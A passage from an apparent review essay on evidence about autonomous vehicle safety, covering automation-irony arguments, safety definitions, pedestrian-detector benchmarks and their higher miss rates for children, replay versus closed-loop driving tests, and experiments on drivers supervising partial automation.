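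Automation gives the operator less practice at controlling the plant by hand. A skilled operator changes a plant's output smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. Bainbridge reasoned that a skilled operator who has only watched for months may have become a beginner again. Something has usually gone wrong when the operator takes over, so the job then demands more skill than normal. The operator also needs time to understand what the process is doing. Some operators of manual plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

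Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. Having them keep a log does not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing them. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. If a car's steering system steadily corrected for a soft tyre, the driver would not feel the pull until the system could no longer compensate.

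Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the most operator training. She saw no role for a person in handling failures that develop within seconds. She argued that engineers must provide a reliable automatic response to such failures, and that if they cannot, and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the process. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb may give a car only about two seconds to respond.

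Bainbridge's evidence came from trained plant operators and pilots. Motorists vary more in ability and get far less training, which is why the International Transport Forum considered shared driving risky. It recommended avoiding handovers from machine to driver, or allowing them only where a bad handover would not kill or seriously injure anyone. But drivers still practise whenever they switch the system off, and they may only need to brake in an emergency. Bainbridge's argument applies most directly to partial automation, and researchers have tested it in experiments on lapses in drivers' attention. It applies to robotaxis only through the remote staff who help when a car gets stuck.

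### Accidents without a broken part

Removing the driver does not resolve a concern raised by Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose idea of a mindset the São Paulo team had borrowed. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* includes among her lessons that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A car whose lidar often fails may still be safe if it always pulls over when that happens. A car in which every part works can still cause harm through the way its parts, the street and other people interact.

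Robotaxis in San Francisco are an example. When a car's software cannot interpret a scene, stopping is sensible, and the perception, planning and brakes may all work as designed. But if the scene is a fire, the stopped car may block a fire engine. The city's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, many of which interfered with its work, though nobody has definitively shown that the interference injured anyone. A crash survey would not record a blocked fire engine. Leveson also objects to explaining accidents as chains of events, because investigators then tend to focus on technical faults and operator errors and miss the wider causes. NHTSA's "critical reason" is the last event in such a chain.

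In *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner asked how anyone could prove learned software reliable before putting it on the road. Carmakers normally write requirements for the whole vehicle, break them down into specifications for each part, build the parts and test each level against its specification. They list several problems with applying this method to software that learns from data. The software's requirements are only implicit in its training examples. If no written specification mentions pedestrians in long dark coats, for example, engineers have no specification for that case to test against. A small change in the input can make the network fail, and engineers cannot read its reasoning. Some of the algorithms are not deterministic, so the same test can give different results.

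Under the car industry's method, engineers can also take credit for a driver's ability to keep control after a fault. Without a driver, they have to justify that credit another way or do without it. Koopman and Wagner suggested adding conventional software that monitors the learned system while it drives, and Waymo applies the same idea with a separate layer that checks each path.

Like most of the 11 warnings in the São Paulo count, these objections are about proof of safety rather than measured harm. They are also a problem for the optimists, because RAND's early-launch scenario requires proof in advance that the cars are safer than people.

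### Redefining safety without a driver

In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and the lawyer William Widen argue that the definition of safety needs to change. They criticize both the car industry's standard of no unreasonable risk and the simpler measure that Waymo and Cruise have mostly promoted, that the cars should cause less harm overall than human drivers.

Both definitions rely on unwritten work that drivers do. A person notices that the weather has become too bad to drive in, pulls out of the way of an ambulance, or obeys a law even when breaking it would be harmless. Engineers have to provide for all of this in a driverless car. They also can't list every hazard beforehand, because much of the danger may come from many situations that are each very rare.

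Koopman and Widen propose defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, as shown by a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence). Lower overall risk would be one possible constraint. Others could limit the risk to particular groups, or forbid cars from breaking traffic laws even where breaking them might prevent some crashes. Losses would include harm to society, such as a blocked fire engine, and a pattern of losses could count for more than the individual losses added together. They also drop the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, so a car that leaves the conditions it was designed for would still have to respond acceptably.

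One of their hypothetical cases, in which automation halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, shows why total deaths are not enough to judge safety. Pedestrians were nearly a fifth of American road deaths in 2018, so about 20 of every 100 deaths before the change would be pedestrians. Afterwards there would be 50 deaths, 40 of them pedestrians, and deaths among everyone else would have fallen from 80 to 10. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives a more extreme case, in which total deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but all of the dead are children on school crossings hit by speeding cars that ran a red light.

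Koopman and Widen acknowledge that some of their proposed constraints might reduce a system's net safety benefit. For every 100 deaths that occur now, a regulator who rejected the car in the first example would be accepting 50 that the car would have prevented. That choice may be rare in practice, because the regulator could tell a company to fix the danger to pedestrians and keep the rest of the gain. Crash data cannot settle the moral question of whether a government should ever refuse a net saving of lives because the remaining deaths fall unfairly.

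### Mixed traffic and extra travel

Automated cars will share the road with human drivers for decades, and some of the risk will depend on how the two interact. Researchers study this mostly in simulation. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Benefits Estimation Model for Automated Vehicle Operations* also uses traffic simulation to estimate the benefits of automated vehicles.

Close following led to more near-collisions in the simulations that Tafidis and colleagues reviewed, and an example with three cars in a line shows why. Each car travels at 30 metres per second (67 miles per hour). The car in front brakes at 6 metres per second squared and stops in 75 metres. The automated car in the middle reacts after half a second, and the human driver 30 metres behind it reacts 1.5 seconds later.

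| | Automated car leaves 60 m | Automated car leaves 15 m |
|---|---|---|
| Braking the automated car needs | 3.75 m/s² | 6 m/s² |
| Braking the human driver behind then needs | 4.3 m/s² | 7.5 m/s² |

With the longer gap, the automated car can brake gently, and the driver behind has room to do the same. With the shorter gap, the automated car still stops in time, but the driver behind needs nearly all the grip of a dry road and would probably hit it on a wet one. A fleet of only automated cars could use the shorter gap more safely, so the danger is greatest during the transition. The simulated result depends mostly on the gap the modeller chooses, and a company can choose a longer one.

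Automation may also increase travel, because a car that drives itself makes a long commute less tiring and can carry people who cannot drive. Fehr & Peers (2025), a transport consultancy, collected results for automated vehicles from 12 regional travel models. Vehicle miles rose in every model, by 8 to 68 per cent, with an average of 31 per cent. Public transport trips fell by 30 per cent on average. These are modelled results, and they depend heavily on the region and the model.

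Extra distance matters because the number of crashes depends on how far people drive as well as on the crash rate. Suppose people in a region drive 10 billion miles a year and crash 5 times per million miles, which makes 50,000 crashes. Automated cars then replace all of their cars and crash half as often, 2.5 times per million miles. If the distance stays the same, the region has 25,000 crashes. If the distance doubles to 20 billion miles, it has 50,000 again. In general, the number of crashes changes by the ratio of the new crash rate to the old one, multiplied by the ratio of the new distance to the old one.

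| Crash rate compared with human drivers | Same distance | 31% more | 68% more | Twice the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | −10% | +18% | +51% | +80% |
| 50% lower | −50% | −34% | −16% | 0% |
| 90% lower | −90% | −87% | −83% | −80% |

The doubling in the example is more than any of the 12 models produced, so extra travel on its own probably wouldn't cancel a 50 per cent improvement. It could easily cancel a 10 per cent improvement, the level at which RAND's early cars go on sale, because that would take only 11 per cent more travel. Kalra and Groves include the effect of automation on travel among their model's inputs, so a user can test this.

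Extra travel benefits the people who choose to make the trips, but pedestrians who gain nothing from it also face more cars. Koopman and Widen add that buses and trains are far safer than cars, so robotaxis as safe as human drivers would still increase deaths if they drew their passengers from public transport. Losing those passengers could also reduce funding for buses and trains.

### What later evidence can test

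The claim that automated cars crash less per mile can be tested mainly for Waymo, because IIHS reports that other operators release little or no mileage data. The missing data also makes it hard to test RAND's premise that automated cars improve with use. Researchers would need crash rates from several companies over several years, adjusted for the roads each fleet drove.

Comparing death rates will take longer. At the 2024 national rate, human drivers would have had about 2.4 deaths over Waymo's first 200 million driverless miles, too few for a firm comparison. Those miles are about 0.006 per cent of what Americans drive in a year, too small a share to show how automation changes a country's travel, though researchers could survey local robotaxi passengers on whether they would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home.

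Crash investigators can check whether automation causes new kinds of failure, a possibility that the human-error argument tends to leave out. They can also find out whether failures come from broken parts or, as Leveson would expect, from working parts that interact badly. The IIHS researchers sorted crashes by type of error, so crash records could show whether automated cars avoid only crashes caused by inattention or also those caused by bad decisions.

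## Tests of single components and why they mostly report gains

All 40 papers on single components in the São Paulo review presented AI as lowering risk. Much of that agreement comes from how engineers test single components.

### How a component test works

A benchmark for pedestrian detection starts with images recorded by a car driving through a city. Annotators draw a box around each pedestrian, and researchers run a detector on the same images. The detector draws its own boxes and gives each a confidence score between 0 and 1. Under the usual rule, it has found a pedestrian if the overlap between its box and the annotators' box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

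Suppose the images contain 100 pedestrians and the detector draws 95 boxes, 90 of them around real pedestrians. Its recall, the share of pedestrians it found, is 90 per cent, so its miss rate is 10 per cent. Its precision, the share of its boxes that are correct, is 90 ÷ 95, or about 95 per cent. Engineers can trade recall for precision, or the reverse. If the software ignores every box below a high confidence threshold, the car will brake for fewer shadows but miss more people. Average precision, the most common summary score, combines precision and recall across all thresholds.

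In track tests, engineers pull a dummy into a car's path and record whether the car stops and, if it doesn't, how fast it hits the dummy.

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 34,720 images from 31 European cities. The images contained 194,909 pedestrians more than 60 pixels tall. Three of the detectors were versions of YOLOv12, a fast general-purpose model, and the other five were built or trained to detect pedestrians. The table gives the miss rates of four of those five at different confidence thresholds.

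| Detector | Threshold 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 1.2% | 5.6% | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| CSP | 12.6% | 25.1% | 35.8% | 52.2% |
| MGAN | 15.1% | 41.9% | 44.4% | 47.0% |
| ALFNet | 7.2% | 34.1% | 43.9% | 60.6% |

Cascade R-CNN had the lowest miss rate of the eight detectors. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed about one pedestrian in twelve. A car using it wouldn't necessarily miss the same share, because it gets many images of each person and may also have lidar and radar.

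A paper that introduces a new method normally compares its scores with those of earlier methods. *DriveMamba* (2026), which presents an end-to-end driving network, reports a typical set of scores, covering detection, prediction of other vehicles' paths, the distance between the planned path and a human driver's path, and how often the planned path would hit something. The scores of earlier methods can be wrong. Earlier software converted obstacles into squares half a metre wide, so it counted some collisions that would not have happened. *DriveMamba* recalculates the earlier methods' scores using the vehicles' actual outlines.

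### Why the results are positive

Component tests compare a new algorithm with an older one. If a new detector cuts the miss rate from 12 to 8 per cent, its developers correctly report an improvement. Engineers need a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system can cause harm, to judge whether 8 per cent is tolerable on a road, because that depends on what the misses lead to. Nascimento and colleagues noted that this analysis was missing from the field. If the new detector had done worse than the old one, people would have concluded that the method failed, and hardly anyone would have taken the result as evidence that AI makes cars dangerous.

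These tests also don't measure crashes. Researchers can use crash records to check a feature such as emergency braking once it is on sale, but most component papers describe software that no customer has used. Both reasons follow directly from how the tests work, so they are well established.

A third reason is that some harm depends on other parts of the car or on people. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* cites an analysis concluding that learned parts can create new hazards by interacting with people.

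*Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of other parts of the system by running a driving network through 433 simulated scenes, with and without a conventional rule that limits the car's speed according to the vehicle ahead. The car ran into the vehicle in front in about 15 scenes with the rule and 76 without it. A benchmark of the network alone would have given the same score in both cases.

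The fourth reason, that journals and conferences prefer improvements, is plausible but unproven. Medical researchers can compare a register of trials with the trials that were published. Driving research has no such register, so nobody knows how many failed detectors went unpublished. Gao and colleagues list their failed variants as one of their paper's three main contributions, which suggests that such reports are uncommon but doesn't show how uncommon.

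Researchers often know the weak points of the components they build. Among the 48 positive papers in the São Paulo count, one on traffic lights left severe weather and night-time for future work, and one on speed bumps left night-time for future work. Both papers still counted as positive.

### One missed frame in a thousand

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1 frame out of every 1,000, and the camera takes ten frames a second. A car at 30 miles per hour covers about 13 metres in the time it takes to record ten frames. If each miss is independent of the others, like a roll of the dice, the probability of missing the same person ten times in a row is

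(1/1,000)^10 = 10^-30,

which will never happen on any road. But the misses might instead all fall on one rare kind of pedestrian, such as people in wheelchairs seen from behind. If 1 pedestrian in 1,000 is of that kind, the detector misses that person in all ten frames, and the car never sees them.

Suppose a fleet passes a million pedestrians a day, each in view for ten frames, and its detector misses the pedestrian in 10,000 of those 10 million frames. The score is the same however the misses are distributed. If they are scattered so that everyone is detected in at least some frames, the detector overlooks nobody. If they all fall on the same 1,000 people, it overlooks those people entirely.

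Real detectors fall somewhere in between. Consecutive frames look nearly identical, so a detector that misses someone in one frame will probably miss them in the next. Assuming that misses are independent is therefore too optimistic, but we can't measure by how much from a benchmark that scores each image separately.

Real data on children show how little a rare group affects a detector's overall miss rate. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) labelled 20,115 pedestrians in street images by age, and 591 of them, about 3 per cent, were children. The detector Cascade R-CNN missed 5.1 per cent of the adults and 26.6 per cent of the children, or 5.8 per cent of all pedestrians. If it had missed every child, its overall miss rate would have been 7.9 per cent, still lower than that of six of the other seven detectors in the study.

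### Studies that found weaknesses

Li and colleagues tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four collections. They counted only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and little or not at all hidden, so these were the easier cases. On average, the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of children and 23.8 per cent of adults. All eight did worse on children, and the gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image collection. The gap remained when the researchers randomly removed up to 80 per cent of the adults to make the groups more equal in number. Children are probably missed more often because they take up fewer pixels, and small objects are hard to detect.

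The detectors also got worse in the dark and in the rain.

| Average miss rate of the eight detectors | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| Night | 37.7% | 63.2% |
| Dry | 17.9% | 39.2% |
| Rain | 29.1% | 50.6% |

Individual detectors differed widely from these averages. At night, Cascade R-CNN's miss rate for adults rose from 4.5 to 6.8 per cent, while that of PRNet, a detector designed for partly hidden pedestrians, rose from 34.8 to 72.6 per cent. Rain barely changed how often the four general-purpose detectors missed adults, so nearly all of the increase in rain came from the four specialised ones. The figures for children are less certain than those for adults, because the percentages imply only 71 children in the night images and probably about 20 in the rain images. Most of the night images also came from a separate collection, so darkness may not explain all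 of the increase at night.

The study's result on skin tone received more press coverage, but it changed in the revised version. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Greater risk of being hit* reported the figures from the first version, in which detection was 7.52 per cent more accurate for light-skinned pedestrians than for dark-skinned ones. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* added that the gap grew in poor light. In the revised version, the detectors missed 30.2 per cent of light-skinned pedestrians and 29.7 per cent of dark-skinned ones, a difference of 0.44 points that is not statistically significant. At night they also missed slightly more light-skinned pedestrians. Three of the general-purpose detectors did perform significantly worse on light-skinned pedestrians.

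The study therefore no longer supports the headline about skin tone, though the finding about children held up. It doesn't show that skin tone never matters, because all its skin-tone data came from one American collection with 789 dark-skinned pedestrians. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) summarises an earlier test in which two detectors from the R-CNN family made more correct detections of light-skinned people.

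Companies use different software from the detectors in these studies. OECD's *Study Finds AI Bias in Autonomous Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Systems* (2023) acknowledges this, but considers it reasonable to expect similar problems in cars on the road. Li and colleagues point out that Apollo, a real self-driving platform, uses detectors from the YOLO family, which is related to YOLOX, one of the eight detectors they tested. Commercial systems probably have far more training data and often have lidar, which doesn't depend on daylight. Outsiders can't test these systems, and King's College London reported that the researchers wanted manufacturers to disclose more about how they train their detectors and how well the detectors perform.

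Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed pedestrians more often from the side than from the front or back. This matters more directly for crashes, because someone crossing the road in front of a car is usually side-on to it. The detectors also did worse on people standing with their legs together. Hiding a pedestrian's legs, as a parked car can, hurt detection more than hiding the head or upper body.

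Other researchers change the images on purpose. Li and colleagues describe DeepTest, which transforms images to imitate camera disturbances, and DeepBillboard, which designs roadside billboards that could cause steering errors. Researchers have also altered road signs so that software misreads them while people still read them correctly. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Driving Safety in Vision-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes small changes to camera images that made detectors misplace real objects and report objects that didn't exist. Unlike most component studies, it also calculates how often the planner could still find a path without a collision. Attacks happen only when someone carries them out, so these results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

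Nascimento and colleagues wrote that few studies took a critical view of individual components. That was true of the 59 papers they reviewed, but it is no longer true of the literature. Like the positive studies, the newer critical ones are limited because they count missed detections instead of injuries. A higher miss rate for children is a good reason to expect more danger to them, but none of these studies measured that danger.

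### When detection scores predict driving

Researchers have to put several detectors into the same car to find out whether a better detector makes a better driver. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) did this in the CARLA driving simulator in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*. They trained eight lidar detectors and kept a half-trained and a fully trained copy of each. They connected each of the 16 to the same planner and drove it along 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in heavy traffic.

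The detectors' average precision had a correlation of 0.81 with the simulator's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. (A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship.) The nuScenes Detection Score, which also counts errors in an object's position, size, direction and speed, reached 0.85. Higher scores on both measures went with fewer collisions, with a correlation strength of about 0.90. Giving more weight to nearby objects raised the strength of the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.96.

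This is the best evidence that component gains are real gains. It is also useful in practice, because computing the detection scores took about four minutes per detector, while driving the routes took three days. But including half-trained copies widened the range of detector quality, which tends to raise a correlation. The planner also received the lane and the state of the traffic lights directly from the simulator. Schreier and colleagues caution that a different planner might rely on different information about the objects.

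Schreier and colleagues' results also count against judging a detector by how much its errors change the planner's decisions. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposed this approach, under which missing a parked car far behind would not lower the detector's score. People shown examples agreed with this measure more often than with the standard scores. Schreier and colleagues tried two simpler measures of the same kind, based on how far the planned path moved, and the better one had a correlation of only 0.78 with the driving score.

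### Replay and closed-loop tests

Researchers score an end-to-end network on the path it plans. The easier way to do this is open-loop testing, or replay, in which the network receives a recorded view and proposes a path for the next few seconds. The car never follows that path, and the next view comes from the recording. In a closed-loop test, usually in a simulator, the car follows the network's path, so the network's decisions affect what it sees next.

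A small steering error shows why replay and closed-loop tests can disagree. Suppose a network always steers one degree too far to the right. At 30 miles per hour, the car would be about 0.9 metres off course after four seconds. In replay, the next test starts from the human driver's position, so the error never grows. In a closed loop, the car is 1.9 metres off course after eight seconds and possibly in the next lane. Its view of the road is also from an angle that careful human drivers rarely recorded, so the network has had little training in how to recover.

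Replay also leaves out other people's reactions. If the car cuts in front of another vehicle, that vehicle continues along its recorded path. Guan and colleagues point out that if replay scores a path by its distance from the human's path, it penalises safe alternatives. A network that waits behind a cyclist where the human overtook will score badly.

Some benchmarks address these problems more fully than others. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classifies the first version of NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, as replay, although its score counts collisions and road departures over four simulated seconds. The paper classifies Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator, as fully closed-loop.

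Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for systems tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. For eight systems, the rankings by NAVSIM's total score and Bench2Drive's driving score had a correlation of 0.90. The correlation with Bench2Drive was 0.83 for the part of the NAVSIM score that measures progress along the route, and only 0.45 for the part that measures avoided collisions.

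The low figure for collisions is less alarming than it looks, because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that part, which left little difference to rank them by. Bench2Drive's driving score also rewards finishing the route, so it doesn't measure safety alone. SafeDrive, the system with the best collision score, came third in replay and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. But they also say that under the scoring rules used for these eight results, slow driving is reported separately and the time limit is relaxed, so those penalties may not explain the drop.

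The older replay measure, distance from the human driver's path, did much worse. Its rank correlation with closed-loop driving was −0.36, where −1 would be ideal, and the sample of seven systems was too small to distinguish that from zero. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues compared 83 planners and found almost no relationship between the two. Wang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which a simple network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, matched the best path scores of its time.

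Cao and colleagues tried to improve replay tests by adding the views a car would have after a mistake. They used 244 recorded scenes and generated 4,164 artificial ones, with the car up to two metres to either side of the human driver's position. Each planner drove the recorded scene first, and the artificial views nearest to where it ended up counted most towards its score. The new score accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70 per cent for ordinary replay with the same scoring rules. Their method became the second version of NAVSIM. The experiment gave the planners perfect information about their surroundings, so it tested planning but not perception.

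The newest results, from November 2026, are much less favourable to replay. Gao and colleagues ran several published systems in AlpaSim, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays four metres from its route, and otherwise scores up to 1 for progress.

| System | Replay score (NAVSIM, out of 100) | Closed-loop score (AlpaSim, out of 1) | Scenes scored zero, out of 433 |
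|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 | 217 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 | 245 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 | 299 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.774 | 63 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 35 |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 0.377 | 247 |

DrivoR had the best replay score but failed half of the scenes. The rank correlation between the two scores for these six systems is −0.6, although six systems are too few for a firm estimate. In 140 of DrivoR's 217 failures, the car left the road or its route, as one would expect if small steering errors added up. In another 55, it hit the vehicle ahead.

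Part of the gap arose because Lao Siji, which Gao and colleagues built, and py123d_garage had been trained in AlpaSim on other scenes, while the other four systems had not. Gao and colleagues also used the 433 scenes to choose among versions of their own system. Lao Siji and WA-JEPA both scored 0.46 in HUGSIM, a simulator in which neither had been trained. DrivoR still scored only 0.32 there, so its replay score was a poor predictor of its performance in both simulators.

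What each experiment changed may help explain why these findings differ from those of Schreier and colleagues. Schreier and colleagues swapped only the detector, whereas the systems in the NAVSIM comparisons differ in their sensors, networks and training data. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo study in which replay errors similarly predicted closed-loop failures within one family of networks but not across families. A company improving its own system can therefore learn more from a component score than a regulator comparing two companies can.

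Closed-loop tests have faults of their own. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, October 2026) reports a fault in the software that runs Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test. The standard controller, which turns a network's path into steering, often ignored that path and steered towards the next point on the route instead, in some scenarios for more than half of all frames. When the researchers stopped this, the score of UniAD, one of the field's most cited networks, fell from 53.4 to 19.8 on a ten-route subset, while VAD, a similar network, stayed at about 52.

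They also tested a program that ignored its sensors and drove towards the route points at a constant 5 metres per second, about 11 miles per hour. It scored 48.6. Wang and colleagues estimated that scores normally vary by about 5 points between runs of the same system, so the standard test could barely distinguish either network from this program. The benchmark's comfort score had a similar flaw. It mostly measured how long a car stood still, so cars that got stuck were rated the most comfortable.

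UniAD ranked last among the eight systems that Wang and colleagues compared, so a lower score would leave their correlation of 0.90 unchanged. The other seven could change rank, though, if the controller also steered for some of them.

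## Experiments with people supervising automation

Tests of components, and even closed-loop tests of a whole driving network, usually leave out the human driver. In partial automation, the driver has to handle whatever the car can't, often without any alert. If the car fails to detect a bag in the road, the outcome depends on whether the driver sees the bag, realises that the car won't avoid it, and steers in time.

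Most researchers test drivers in simulators, where a mistake hurts nobody. A few use closed tracks, and others fit cameras to ordinary cars and record people's behaviour for weeks. Researchers typically measure where drivers look, what they do with their hands, and their takeover time, which is the time between an alert or hazard and the driver steering or braking.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

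In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues put 106 Volvo employees, none of whom developed automation, in a self-steering Volvo on a Swedish test track. For half an hour the car followed a robot-driven lead car almost perfectly, at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The lead car then swerved to reveal an obstacle about three seconds ahead, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag.

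The first 30 drivers got only brief instructions to supervise, and their car braked for the obstacle by itself. Eleven of them took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

For the other 76, the car did not respond to the obstacle, and the researchers added safeguards. All 76 got reminders if they looked away for too long. Sixteen read a short manual that stressed their responsibility. The other 60 took a 30-minute class, which explained that the car doesn't detect objects on the road, and half of them also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

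| Preparation | Hands | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Driver's choice | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Class | Driver's choice | Inflatable car | 15 | 3 |
| Class | Driver's choice | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Class | On the wheel | Inflatable car | 15 | 5 |
| Class | On the wheel | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Total | | | 76 | 21 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) crashed, even though they had their eyes on the obstacle. The reminders kept people looking at the road and holding the wheel, but the differences in crashes between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. One driver said they did not intervene "because I trusted the car".

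Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reanalysed the recordings of the same 76 people. After the drive, each driver had rated their trust in the car to handle the obstacle. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed, compared with none of the 26 who reported low trust. The typical high-trust driver began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, about 21 metres away, while the typical low-trust driver began 1.9 seconds before, about 37 metres away. About half of those who crashed never steered. Drivers who had to hold the wheel steered no earlier than those who didn't, which suggests that hands-free systems would not make this problem worse. Pipkorn and colleagues add that hands on the wheel might still help if the car suddenly steered the wrong way.

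These experiments are good evidence that looking at the road isn't enough to prevent a crash, but poor evidence of how often drivers would fail in traffic. With 76 drivers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the crash rate runs from about 19 to 39 per cent. No group drove without automation, so the experiments don't show how many people would have hit the bag while steering for themselves. The drivers also knew they were in a test, and some said that hitting the obstacle probably wouldn't have been dangerous. They rated their trust after the event, so crashing may have affected their answers.

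### How long a takeover takes

The Volvo drivers had about three seconds once the obstacle came into full view. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. In that time, a car travels 36 metres at 30 miles per hour and 85 metres at 70 miles per hour.

The averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so it mostly reflects how long people chose to wait. Comparisons within a study are more informative because only one condition changes.

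| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Any alert, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual alert only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and for sound or vibration rest on five or fewer studies each.

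Average takeover time is a weak guide to safety because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. Marieke Martens, who worked on the pooled analysis, made this point in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (Martens and Zhang, 2020) and added that the analysis measured how fast people took over, not how well. The average also leaves out drivers who never took over, like half of those who crashed in Volvo's experiment, because they have no takeover time.

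Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis also examined the quality of takeovers in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies. Faster takeovers were associated with harsher braking and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. This doesn't mean that reacting quickly is dangerous, because emergencies force people to act fast and also make crashes more likely. Zhang and colleagues found that traffic lengthened takeovers by about half a second, whereas Sekadakis and Yannis found shorter takeovers in heavier traffic and suggested that drivers were more alert.

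Drivers vary so much in how long they need to take control that a fixed warning time can't suit everyone. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 papers and proposed that the car predict how long its driver will need and add a margin. If the margin is too long, drivers may treat the request as a false alarm.

That proposal fits Level 3 cars, but a Level 2 car may fail without prompting the driver to take over. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* based its tests on two real crashes in which drivers relied too heavily on the automation and the car gave no warning before the impact. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator experiment with 32 people in which the automation reached its limits in a bend and every participant ended up in the oncoming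 lane.

### A month with the same car

Researchers at IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars for four weeks to 14 drivers who had never used partial automation, and filmed them (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*). The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Tesla's Autopilot switched on. At the time, Autopilot measured attention only by whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the wheel. If it sensed none, it showed a reminder, then added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

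The drivers triggered 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26 per cent, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of reminders that escalated fell by 64 per cent, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the reminders and how to stop them by nudging the wheel, sometimes with a knee. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the last week than in the first.

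Reminders also went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel but weren't turning it enough for the sensor, which happened in about half of the first-stage cases. Mueller and colleagues conclude that safeguards can shape behaviour, and the fall in escalations supports this. However, this safeguard taught people to nudge the wheel, and the researchers did not measure whether they drove more safely.

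The other trial used Volvos with the Pilot Assist system. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (*Rinse and repeat*, 2024) recorded how often 29 drivers ate, groomed themselves, handled a phone or did other tasks that needed their eyes and hands. Volvo changed the software twice during the study, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups.

| Share of time on distracting tasks | Unaided, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Unaided, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
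|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

The IIHS said in its press release *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that all three groups were distracted more often with Pilot Assist than without it. This was true in the second two-week period, but in the first, groups A and B were less distracted with the system on, perhaps because they were careful while it was new to them.

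The later rise in those two groups fits the idea that trust grows with use, but it is based on very little driving. Group B used Pilot Assist for only 0.6 hours in weeks 3 and 4, so its 24.7 per cent comes from about nine minutes of distraction. Group C's results are more reliable, because they come from 26 hours of use over the month, but they show no growth. Those drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. Group C also drove far more on motorways and had training that emphasised the system's benefits. Drivers in all the groups chose when to switch the system on, and may have done so on easy stretches of road where they would have picked up a phone anyway.

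### From a reliable car to an unprepared driver

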